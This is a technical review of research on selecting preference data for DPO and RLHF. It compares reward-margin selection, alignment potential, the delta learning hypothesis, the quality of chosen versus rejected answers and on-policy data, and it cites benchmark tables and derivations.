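Moderate support from both sources can count for more than strong support from one. A pair with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.8 gets 0.94, while a pair with 0.9 and 0.5 gets 0.90 and a pair with 0.9 and 0.1 gets only 0.50.

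They compared this rule with simpler ones by training Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets. The table gives win rates with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Training pairs | TL;DR summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest explicit margins | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Explicit margins near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative explicit margins | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
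| Largest implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Neither margin was reliable alone. Selecting by the implicit margin did worse than random choice on summaries, and the explicit margin did slightly worse than random on HH-RLHF. BeeS came first or close to first on all three datasets. Beating the full dataset is only limited evidence for BeeS, however, because 2,000 random pairs also did so on two of the three.

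The tests with larger models are more informative, because in them a random subset usually did clearly worse than the full dataset. Deng and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-3-8B on 6,000 pairs, a tenth of the data, from each of two versions of UltraFeedback. On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, random subsets scored 0.8 to 8.3 points below the full dataset, while BeeS subsets scored 1.4 to 4.1 points above it. On the original UltraFeedback answers, the implicit margin alone did almost as well as the combination (19.3% versus 19.5% for one model, 29.7% versus 30.0% for the other).

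Their training curves also weaken the argument from ease of learning. The loss fell about as fast on pairs with strongly negative margins as on pairs with strongly positive ones. A wide contrast is easy to learn whichever answer is labeled better, so fast learning doesn't show that the label is right.

### Subtracting the margin that the policy already has

A wide explicit margin may be wasted on a policy that already separates the two answers. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, start from the fact that earlier work recommended both large explicit margins and small implicit ones, which often means different pairs. Their solution uses the equation behind DPO. For a policy that has fully learned a reward, the implicit margin of every pair equals the explicit margin. The distance between the two margins therefore measures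 how much the policy still has to learn from the pair. They call it alignment potential:

$$M_{AP} = \big|\,m_{\text{explicit}}\,\big| - \big|\,m_{\text{implicit}}\,\big|$$

For the goldfish poems halfway through training, this is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

A reward model scores both answers to every prompt, and the untrained policy supplies the implicit margins. The formula above would make every implicit margin 0 before training, so Huang and colleagues use a measure from SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. In SimPO, an answer's implicit reward is $\beta$ times its log-probability divided by its length. If each goldfish poem has 40 tokens and $\beta$ is 2, the chosen poem gets 2 × (−60/40) = −3.0 and the rejected one 2 × (−58/40) = −2.9. The implicit margin is −0.1, and the alignment potential is 3 − 0.1 = 2.9. The developer ranks all pairs by alignment potential and trains on those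 at the top.

The absolute values guard against mistakes by the reward model. In one pair, the reward model preferred the wrong answer by 6.2 points, while the policy preferred the right one by 5.5. Simple subtraction gives 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average for that measure, and would rank this mislabeled pair near the top. Subtracting the absolute values gives 0.7, below that measure's average of 1.3. However, a pair with margins of the same size that the reward model ranks correctly and the policy gets badly wrong also scores 0.7, although such pairs are the most useful for training.

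Huang and colleagues used the measure to select 40% of two datasets, about 24,000 pairs each, and trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on them with SimPO. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 2.5 points higher for Llama and 6.2 points higher for Gemma than with random subsets of the same size, and the Arena-Hard win rate was 4.7 and 7.1 points higher. Selecting by either margin alone helped less.

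They also had the policies write new prompts and answers, and added the best 10,000 new pairs to 10,000 existing ones. With SimPO, Llama then scored 43.8% on AlpacaEval 2, against 35.8% when 10,000 ordinary UltraFeedback pairs were added instead. With DPO the advantage almost disappeared (42.8% against 42.7%), so the value of the selection depends on the training method.

Deng and colleagues select for large implicit margins and Huang and colleagues for small ones, yet both report gains. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the margins come from different models. BeeS computes them with a small model already trained on part of the dataset, so a large positive margin is further evidence for the label. Alignment potential computes them with the policy before training, so a large margin means that the policy already strongly favours one answer.

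### Varied or uniform preference strengths

A dataset can have the same average margin with all pairs near that average or with a mixture of close and lopsided pairs. Lin and colleagues argue for uniformity. Suppose that a share $p$ of annotators would prefer the chosen answer. An ideal loss would give weight $p$ to that ranking and $1-p$ to the reverse, but a dataset with one label per pair gives it a weight of 1. They derive the mean squared difference between the two losses:

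$$\text{MSE} = \Big[\mathrm{Var}(p) + \big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^2\Big]\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^2\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the reward model's score difference. If $p$ is 0.8 for every pair, the bracket is 0 + 0.2² = 0.04. If $p$ is 0.6 for half the pairs and 1.0 for the other half, the average is still 0.8, but the variance adds 0.04 and the bracket doubles to 0.08.

The formula splits the error into a product, which is valid only if $p$ and the size of $\Delta$ are unrelated. A good reward model violates this condition because it gives large differences where $p$ is high. If the reward model scores a pair as a tie, the two losses are equal.

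The experiments support selection by margin. Lin and colleagues trained a first reward model on HH-RLHF, ranked the pairs by the difference between its scores for the two answers, and trained new reward models on the top 40% to 90%. They then trained policies with these reward models and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the dataset's chosen answers. They also tested DPO on pairs selected by their implicit margins.

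| Policy and method | All pairs | Best random subset | Best wide-margin subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Llama 3B, RLHF | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, RLHF | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B, RLHF | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

For Llama-2, reward-model accuracy hardly differed between the wide-margin and random subsets, so this usual measure would not have shown the benefit. The experiments can't show whether more uniform margins helped, because removing the closest pairs both raised the average margin and lowered the variance. In the best Llama-2 subset, the average rose from 1.28 to 1.89 while the variance fell from 1.13 to 0.93. A test of uniformity would have to vary the spread while holding the average fixed.

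### Delta learning

In the strongest version of the view, a difference in quality is enough to improve a policy even when both answers are worse than what the policy could write itself. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) states two conditions for this. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers must hurt the policy or fail to help it, and preference training on the same pairs must make the policy's own answers better than the chosen ones.

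They first removed all UltraFeedback answers written by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Training that model to imitate the remaining chosen answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 59.0. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, imitation lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1, and DPO raised it to 64.5.

A controlled test replaced quality with something easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. The 3B model averaged 5.9 headings per answer before training.

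| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model on pairs that preferred three headings to two taught it to write far more than three, even though it already wrote more than three before training. Control runs show that the difference between the paired answers caused this, not DPO in general. The result is also a warning, because the pairs taught the model to add headings but not when to stop, and it turned nearly every word into a heading.

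Another test used real differences in quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the weaker Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the same 50,000 prompts. The 8B model's average score was 63.9 before further training. It was 62.7 after the model learned to imitate its own answers, 64.3 after DPO trained it to prefer its own answers to the weaker model's, and 63.2 after DPO with the preference reversed. The gain of 0.4 is small, but the 8B model could already produce the chosen answers.

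Geng and colleagues then tried to replace an expensive dataset. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, had collected answers to 271,000 prompts from strong models with up to 72 billion parameters and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting policy, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from an even smaller one of the same family. Nobody judged the answers, and model size alone decided the label. The averages cover 11 benchmarks:

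| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Policy's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several models | 63.0 |

The best small-model dataset, built with Qwen 3B, matched the original, but the 1.5B row is better evidence for the hypothesis. Qwen 3B is about as good as the starting policy on average and scores twice as high on the MATH benchmark (63.1 against 31.2). In the 1.5B row, the chosen answers came from a model more than 11 points below the policy, and the policy still gained 2.1 points.

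Labels based on model size were also fairly accurate. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of them in the best dataset, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a score of 62.9. A second policy, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the small-model recipe and to 54.8 with its developers' preference data.

### How wide the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues tested how large a quality gap a policy needs by building 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated each model's answers from 1 to 5. The trained policy improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, but larger gaps brought no further improvement. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve.

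Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, left the policy worse than it was at the start. The probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was pushing the policy away from rejected answers that were better than its own. Raising the quality of the chosen answer helped little once it reached the policy's own level. By contrast, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that the quality of the chosen answer matters more than the gap in quality between the two answers.

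The theoretical argument uses a much simpler learner, a classifier that sorts points into two classes. Its weights form an arrow $\theta$ in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and the true arrow $\theta^*$. A student learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher $\theta_c$ to those of a worse teacher $\theta_r$. Averaged over all points, each update moves the student in the direction

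$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the better and worse teachers make with $\theta^*$. The update's component along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second, however bad both are. Errors that the teachers share cancel in the subtraction. The remaining errors hurt only if they line up with the student's own, which is unlikely in high dimensions because two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, more than 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of such teacher pairs to improve the student. If training runs too long, the student also picks up the teachers' errors.

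Developers have since used the idea at scale. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the open model family of that name, describes preference pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The Olmo team also had a GPT judge label answers from a pool of mostly strong models, but at first these pairs brought no gain and did worse than the older OLMo 2 data. The team suspected that the answers were too similar. According to RLHF Book's *from research to practice*, the slides that accompany Lambert's textbook, the team fixed this by forcing weak models into the pool and using the worst answer as the rejected one.

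Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, extended the test to models that reason at length before answering. They trained an 8B model on mathematics problems, with rejected solutions always from the same 3B model and chosen solutions from models of 4 to 49 billion parameters. As the chosen model got stronger, the gap between a judge's ratings of the two solutions widened. For whether each step followed from the last, it grew from 0.96 to 2.08 on a five-point scale. The trained model's scores in mathematics barely changed, but its scores in science and programming rose steadily. Because only the chosen solutions varied, the experiment can't separate the effect of a wider gap from the effect of better chosen solutions.

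Training on preference pairs can help even when the preferred solution's final answer is no better than the other's. When Lee and colleagues paired solutions from a single model, all four combinations of right and wrong final answers, including wrong preferred to right, raised the policy's mathematics score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. They conclude that much of what the policy learns comes from the quality of the reasoning. The gains could also be a general effect of this kind of training, although the reversed pairs in Geng's experiments did not produce one.

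### Whether wide gaps teach only the obvious

A pair with a wide quality gap may be easy to rank for the wrong reasons. Zhao warns that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, a model may learn to prefer a certain format or refusals, and learn nothing about subtle truthfulness. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) points out that the distinctions that matter in reasoning are between correct solutions and plausible near-misses. Lin and colleagues found that policies got worse when the team kept only about the top 40% to 50% of pairs, and they suspect that the reward model had learned a simplified preference.

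Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, make the objection precise for datasets with one model on each side. Suppose that the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Someone who sees only the bullet points, and guesses when they don't help, will identify the chosen answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\big|\,0.8 - 0.3\,\big| = 75\%$$

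Adding more pairs from the same two models does not change this number. A policy can therefore lower its loss by learning the larger model's traits, whether or not they improve answers.

In the Qwen3 data, the chosen answer was the longer one in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset with answers from many models and labels from a judge. For one pair of models, a simple classifier using only formatting perfectly separated chosen from rejected answers to school mathematics problems. Policies ranked training data built from a single pair of models about 27 points more accurately than the judged data, but learned less that was useful from it. On average, OLMo2-1B-SFT gained 4.8 points from the judged data and lost 0.1 points from the single-pair datasets.

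This contradicts Geng and colleagues, who matched the results of judged datasets using a single pair of models. The two teams used different policies, prompts and generating models, and neither tested the other's setup, so the reason for the disagreement is unknown. Curci and colleagues found that variety in the generating models helps somewhat. When they drew answers from nine models, still without a judge, three of four policies improved more than with a single pair, though much less than with the judged data.

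Supporters of wide margins can answer that the problem comes from how developers create the gap. For chat and multi-turn data, the Olmo 3 team limited the difference in length between the two answers to 100 tokens, so that length could not stand in for quality. Lee and colleagues trained on mathematics alone and found gains in science and programming, which are hard to explain if wide gaps teach only surface habits of mathematical writing.

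Under this view, a moderate gap in quality can be enough. Geng's gains level off at a gap of about half a point on a five-point scale, and *AIR* (2025) found that moderate margins worked best. Filtering by alignment potential also removes pairs that the policy already separates, however far apart their scores are. *$\xi$-DPO* applies a similar limit during training by giving less weight to pairs whose gap in the policy's own probabilities exceeds a threshold. The right threshold varied with the data. Setting it too high on a dataset with small gaps made the policy repeat itself, and setting it too low on one with large gaps weakened the results.

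## The view that the chosen answer must be good

Common ways of widening the margin between two answers also improve the chosen one. A developer who samples sixteen answers instead of four, and keeps the best and the worst, gets a wider margin and a better chosen answer. The benefit that people credit to the margin may therefore come from the chosen answer. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for DPO, using a formula for what DPO learns and experiments that change the two answers separately.

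### What DPO would learn from unlimited data

For a given prompt, let $\pi_+$ be the distribution from which a dataset's chosen answers come and $\pi_-$ the distribution of its rejected answers. If the two answers in a pair are independent draws, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_+(y\mid x)}{\pi_-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

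DPO multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by the ratio of how often the answer is chosen to how often it is rejected. The exponent $1/\beta$ on this ratio strengthens or weakens the correction, and rescaling then makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula holds even if the labels do not follow the Bradley-Terry model.

One special case supports the view. If the reference model wrote the rejected answers, $\pi_-$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and with $\beta = 1$ the two cancel, leaving $\pi_+$. The tuned policy then reproduces the chosen answers, so it can't be better than they are.

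But this limit depends on $\beta$, and with a small $\beta$ DPO can produce a policy much better than its chosen answers. Suppose that the reference model writes careful answers half of the time and careless ones the other half, that it also wrote the rejected answers, and that 60% of the chosen answers are careful. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy is careful 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in all of Pan and colleagues' DPO runs, the exponent is 10. The ratios of 1.2 for careful answers and 0.8 for careless ones then become 6.19 and 0.11, and the best policy is careful 98% of the time.

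Pan and colleagues also use the formula to argue that the rejected answers often matter little. Suppose that rude answers make up 0.1% of the chosen answers and either 20% or 40% of the rejected ones. The ratio of chosen to rejected shares is then 0.005 or 0.0025, and the policy practically stops being rude in both cases. But in the formula, doubling an answer's share of the rejected answers has the same effect as halving its share of the chosen ones, and this effect is large for answers that are common on both sides. The formula is therefore compatible with the view that chosen answers matter more, but doesn't imply it.

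It also describes an ideal that training may never reach. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) gives a more general version that doesn't need independent draws. It replaces the ratio with the odds that annotators prefer one answer to another. If a reward model decides every label, the higher-scoring answer always wins, so these odds are infinite and the loss has no minimum. The policy then learns something that depends on the path training takes and when it stops. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can keep lowering the loss by making the rejected answer less likely, whatever happens to the chosen one.

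### Changing one answer at a time

Pan and colleagues started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning, as Geng and colleagues did. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations. They gathered answers from several sources, scored them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, and sorted five answers per prompt into tiers from best to worst. On UltraFeedback, the tiers' average scores were −0.9, −3.2, −4.2, −4.9 and −8.5.

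The table shows the UltraFeedback results, averaged over three runs. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-corrected, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Chosen / rejected | Score gap | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Low / worst | 3.6 | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
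| Medium / worst | 4.4 | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| High / worst | 5.3 | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Best / worst | 7.6 | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | 4.0 | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best / medium | 3.3 | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | 2.3 | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |

Raising the chosen answer from low to best lifted the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5, while changing the rejected answer moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5. The first comparison doesn't fully isolate the quality of the chosen answer, because improving it also widened the gap between the chosen and rejected answers from 3.6 to 7.6. But the best/low dataset (best chosen answer, low rejected answer) scored 8.7 points higher than low/worst with nearly the same gap. The best/high dataset also beat high/worst with less than half the gap.

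The other benchmarks support the view less clearly. On IFEval, better chosen answers added 0.9 points, while lowering the rejected answers from high quality to the worst added 1.4. On GSM8K the figures were 1.1 and 1.4. The chosen answer therefore matters more than the rejected one mainly for the judge's preference among chat answers.

On Open Assistant 2, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 15.2 to 20.9 with better chosen answers but stayed between 19.2 and 20.9 when only the rejected answers changed. Training on any of these datasets made the policy worse at following instructions. Its IFEval score fell from 74.3 to 66.5 with low-tier chosen answers and to 72.3 with the best ones.

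### Counterfactual pairs

To separate quality from the gap, Pan and colleagues built four more datasets from UltraFeedback, which combined high or low chosen quality with a large or small gap. They then made two counterfactual datasets by keeping the chosen answers of an existing dataset and swapping in the rejected answers of another. The table lists all six by the average score of their chosen answers:

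| Average chosen score | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 (rejected answers swapped) | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 (rejected answers swapped) | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

Win rates depended more on the chosen answers' scores than on the gaps. Better chosen answers raised the win rate by 8.7 points when the gap was about 3.5 and by 7.1 points when it was about 1.4. When the chosen answers stayed the same, a wider gap raised the win rate by only 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other, although the gap more than tripled in the second case. Each extra point of reward-model score in the chosen answers raised the win rate by 2.3 to 4.0 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for each extra point of gap.

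These datasets also show how easy it is to confuse the two effects. Pan and colleagues compare the first and fourth rows as a test of the gap at constant quality and report a gain of 4.6 points, but the chosen answers in the first row also score 0.6 higher. The second row pairs the first row's chosen answers with the fourth row's rejected answers, so it can be used to split the gain into 1.4 points from the rejected answers and 3.2 from the chosen answers.

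### Comparison with plain imitation

If the chosen answer matters most, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone should do almost as well as DPO. Pan and colleagues prove that this is nearly true for one form of DPO, in which the chosen answers are fixed and the current policy keeps writing new rejected answers. When $\beta$ is small, all pairs get roughly equal weight. The downward pushes on the rejected answers then cancel on average, because a policy's probabilities must sum to one and it can't lower the probability of everything it writes. What remains is

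$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big)$$

The first term is the supervised fine-tuning loss, and the second is a weak pull toward the reference model. In the experiment, fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback answers scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and this form of DPO scored 37.6. With Open Assistant 2 data, the scores were 18.7 and 19.0.

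Ordinary DPO on the best/worst pairs scored 36.5, hardly more than imitation. But it clearly beat imitation on MMLU (64.8 against 61.6), IFEval (77.4 against 74.1) and TruthfulQA (62.2 against 57.1), so the policy evidently learned something from the bad answers beyond what it learned from the good ones.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got far worse results from imitation in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback's published chosen answers lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 3.7% to 0.3%, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 9.4%. The researchers suspect that these chosen answers are not good enough to imitate. Pan and colleagues had picked the best answers from a larger pool, which may explain why imitation worked better for them.

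In a study of mathematical reasoning, the contrast between chosen and rejected answers also let DPO succeed when the chosen answers were poor. Lee and colleagues found that imitating solutions from a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, helped their policy, while imitating a 7B model's solutions hurt it. DPO helped about equally whichever model's solutions were the chosen answers. Geng and colleagues likewise found that policies improved when trained with chosen answers worse than their own.

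Good chosen answers, however, achieve little under DPO when the rejected answers are equally good. Pang and colleagues selected 2,000 pairs in which the two answers had the same high score and 2,000 in which they had the same low score. Llama-3-8B scored 2.7% after training on the high-scoring pairs and 2.9% after training on the low-scoring ones, both below its starting score. Mistral-7B scored 4.2% and 3.3%. Pan and colleagues' formula predicts something similar. If the chosen and rejected answers have identical distributions, their ratio is 1 everywhere and the policy doesn't change.

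### Rejected answers with the same quality but different authors

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a small amount of on-policy data helps. For some of the prompts, they sampled eight answers from the starting policy and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This answer replaced the old rejected answer in the pair, and whichever answer in the new pair scored higher became the chosen one.

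With best-tier chosen answers, changing 10% of the pairs in this way raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, and changing 20% raised it to 39.2. With weaker chosen answers, the same changes raised it from 25.8 to 27.7 and 27.4. These figures may overstate the gain, because the reported chosen score belongs to the medium tier and the baseline of 25.8 to the low tier. Against the medium tier's 26.7, the gain is at most 1.0 point. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy answers add to the value of good data but can't make up for poor chosen answers.

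Yet this test also weakens Pan and colleagues' claim about rejected answers. Changing a tenth of the pairs added 4.9 points, more than the 2.9-point gap between the best and worst choices of rejected tier for the whole dataset. They describe the new answers as rejected ones. If most of them were, who wrote a rejected answer can matter more than its score.

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied only which model wrote the rejected answers. The chosen answers were programs by GPT-4o that passed their tests, and every rejected program failed at least one test. A Qwen2.5 policy with 14 billion parameters wrote correct programs 59.7% of the time when the rejected answers came from the original version of the same model, and 63.3% of the time when they came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Training the policy further only to imitate the chosen programs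 gave 60.9%, so using rejected answers from the original model was worse than using none.

In a control run, Cai and colleagues used gibberish of matching length as the rejected answers. The score was again 60.9%, so in this case the policy learned only from the chosen programs. Real but faulty programs from a 3B model raised the score to 62.6%, and still raised it to 62.0% when paired with the wrong prompts. They think that useful rejected answers look like real attempts at the task but are unlikely to come from the policy. When they selected rejected answers from the same 1.5B model, the score was 63.1% with answers the policy was less likely to write and 61.9% with answers it was more likely to write.

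Most of the improvement still came from good answers. Imitating GPT-4o's programs raised the 14B model from 50.4% to 60.2% before any DPO. But a developer who already has good chosen answers can gain several points by choosing the rejected ones well. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from 21 datasets in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They found it critical to pick a rejected answer that scored about two standard deviations below the prompt's average.

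### One policy and one definition of quality

Pan and colleagues trained a single base model using only DPO, so their numbers may not carry over to larger models or other methods. They also used one reward model to define quality throughout. They defend this choice with a test on 10,000 prompts where the reward model and a language-model judge disagreed about the answers. DPO worked better on the pairs the reward model selected.

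That makes the reward model a useful filter, but not necessarily a good measure of quality in general. If it and the AlpacaEval judge both rate the same style highly, choosing the answers it scores highest will raise the win rate even where they are no more correct. This could explain why the chosen answer had a much stronger effect on AlpacaEval 2 than on GSM8K or IFEval. The tiers also mix answers from different models, so the best tier may differ from the low tier in more than quality.

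### Why the result does not carry over to reward models

In DPO, the policy learns to write text like the chosen answer, whereas a reward model only learns to score that answer above the rejected one. The DPO result therefore gives no direct reason to expect that better chosen answers make a better reward model. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* examines reward models trained on datasets in which a model writes $N$ answers to each prompt and the best becomes the chosen one, so a larger $N$ means better chosen answers.

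Suppose that the rejected answer is an independent draw from the same model, and let $F(y)$ be the share of the model's answers that $y$ beats. If every single answer is rare, the paper's formula for the reward that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss reduces to approximately

$$r(y) \approx (N-1)\log F(y) + \text{constant}$$

If one answer beats 90% of the others and another beats 45%, their scores differ by 0.69 with $N = 2$ and by 4.9 with $N = 8$, but the better answer ranks first in both cases. With unlimited data, better chosen answers therefore widen the gaps between scores without changing the ranking, so reward-model accuracy stays the same.

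With limited data, a larger $N$ widens the margins, which makes each comparison more informative, but it also clusters the chosen answers at the top of the quality range and makes comparisons between middling answers rare. Middling answers matter in RLHF because the policy produces many of them. The paper recommends a larger $N$ when labels are scarce and a smaller one when they are cheap.

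## The view that answers should come from the model being trained

Advocates of on-policy data think the source of the answers matters, as well as their quality and the margin between them. They argue that preference training corrects a policy's habits only if those habits appear in the pairs, so the policy or a recent version of it should write the answers. Lambert calls this an important assumption in collecting preference data, but adds that the need for it is not well documented.

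### Learning from text the policy would never write

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) measured how likely Baichuan2-33B, a Chinese-English model, was to write various solutions to mathematics problems. The average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) was about −0.36 for the model's own solutions and −1.43 for the dataset's reference solutions. Over a 200-token solution, the total would be about −72 for the model's own and −286 for the reference, so the model would practically never write the reference solution.

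They then ran DPO with the reference solutions as chosen answers and the model's own as rejected ones. Training raised the log-probability of the chosen answers to −1.27 per token and lowered that of the rejected ones from −0.35 to −0.43. Over 200 tokens, the chosen answer gains about 32 and the rejected one loses about 15, which at their $\beta$ of 0.1 gives a margin of 4.6 inside DPO's loss. The modelled preference is then 99%, so further training on the pair changes the policy very little. Yet the policy is still far more likely to write the rejected solution (a total log-probability of −85) than the chosen one (−255). Two thirds of the margin came from raising the probability of the chosen solution, which is still too unlikely for users to see.

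*P²-DPO* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a policy cannot learn answers its reference model would never generate, because the gradient vanishes. This would be true if those answers had a probability of exactly zero, but language models give every text some probability, and DPO gives every pair the same weight at the first step. Training on one text also changes the probability of similar texts, so a policy can learn general habits from answers it would not generate.

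Yan and colleagues blame the rejected answers. If $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the policy's probabilities for the chosen and rejected answer, the derivatives of DPO's loss satisfy

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi^-}\Big/\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

As the rejected answer becomes less probable, the loss becomes more sensitive to its probability and less sensitive to that of the chosen answer. Both probabilities may then fall, shifting probability to answers that are neither chosen nor rejected in the dataset. The policy's own answers start out more probable, so they take longer to reach this point. However, the loss's gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal and opposite, which weakens the argument. An appendix to the paper also reports gradients of similar size for individual tokens.

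### Reward models on unfamiliar answers

In RLHF, the policy always trains on answers it has just generated, but the reward model may have been trained on answers from another source. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the risk to reward models that cannot represent the true reward exactly. Training finds the approximation that works best for the answers in the dataset, and a different one would work better for the answers the policy generates later.

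Suppose a reward model can score answers only by length, and longer answers are better up to 300 words and worse beyond that. If all its training answers are between 50 and 250 words long, it learns that longer is better and ranks every training pair correctly. If the policy's answers then grow from 300 to 600 words, their scores will keep rising as the answers get worse. More training pairs in the same length range would not help, and the paper concludes that RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

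*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that keeps learning while the policy trains. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. The reward model drops the ambiguous ones and learns to separate those it scores high from those it scores low. Since this adds no new human labels, it can probably improve how the reward model scores new answers but not remove a bias it already has.

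Some rewards remain reliable without being updated during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's confidence in an answer as the reward for Qwen3-1.7B and checked 25,600 of the policy's answers per run against an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, even though the judge had not been calibrated on this policy's answers. The runs were short, and questions with an answer key give the policy less room to exploit the reward than open-ended chat does.

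### Measuring on-policyness, and why it fades

The simplest way to tell whether an answer is on-policy is by its source, which a dataset can record. The alternative is to use likelihood, and *P²-DPO* counts an answer as on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above a small threshold. Any fixed threshold for whole answers penalizes long ones, since even Baichuan's own 200-token solution has a probability of only $e^{-72}$. An average per token is therefore more useful.

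The two measures can disagree. Yan and colleagues also trained the 13-billion-parameter Baichuan2, but reused the 33B model's answers and counted them as on-policy because the models share their training data. These answers had a log-probability of about −0.92 per token under the 13B model, compared with about −1.7 for the reference solutions and for answers from a Qwen model. They were therefore closer to the 13B model's own style than the alternatives were, even though it had not written them. Papers also use the terms differently. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses "off-policy" for answers that the policy itself wrote before training began, which many other papers would call on-policy.

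That stricter usage makes sense because every update moves the policy away from the model that generated the data. Human labelling is slow compared with these updates. Lambert describes a typical contract that delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and notes that Llama 2's developers collected preference data in 14 stages.

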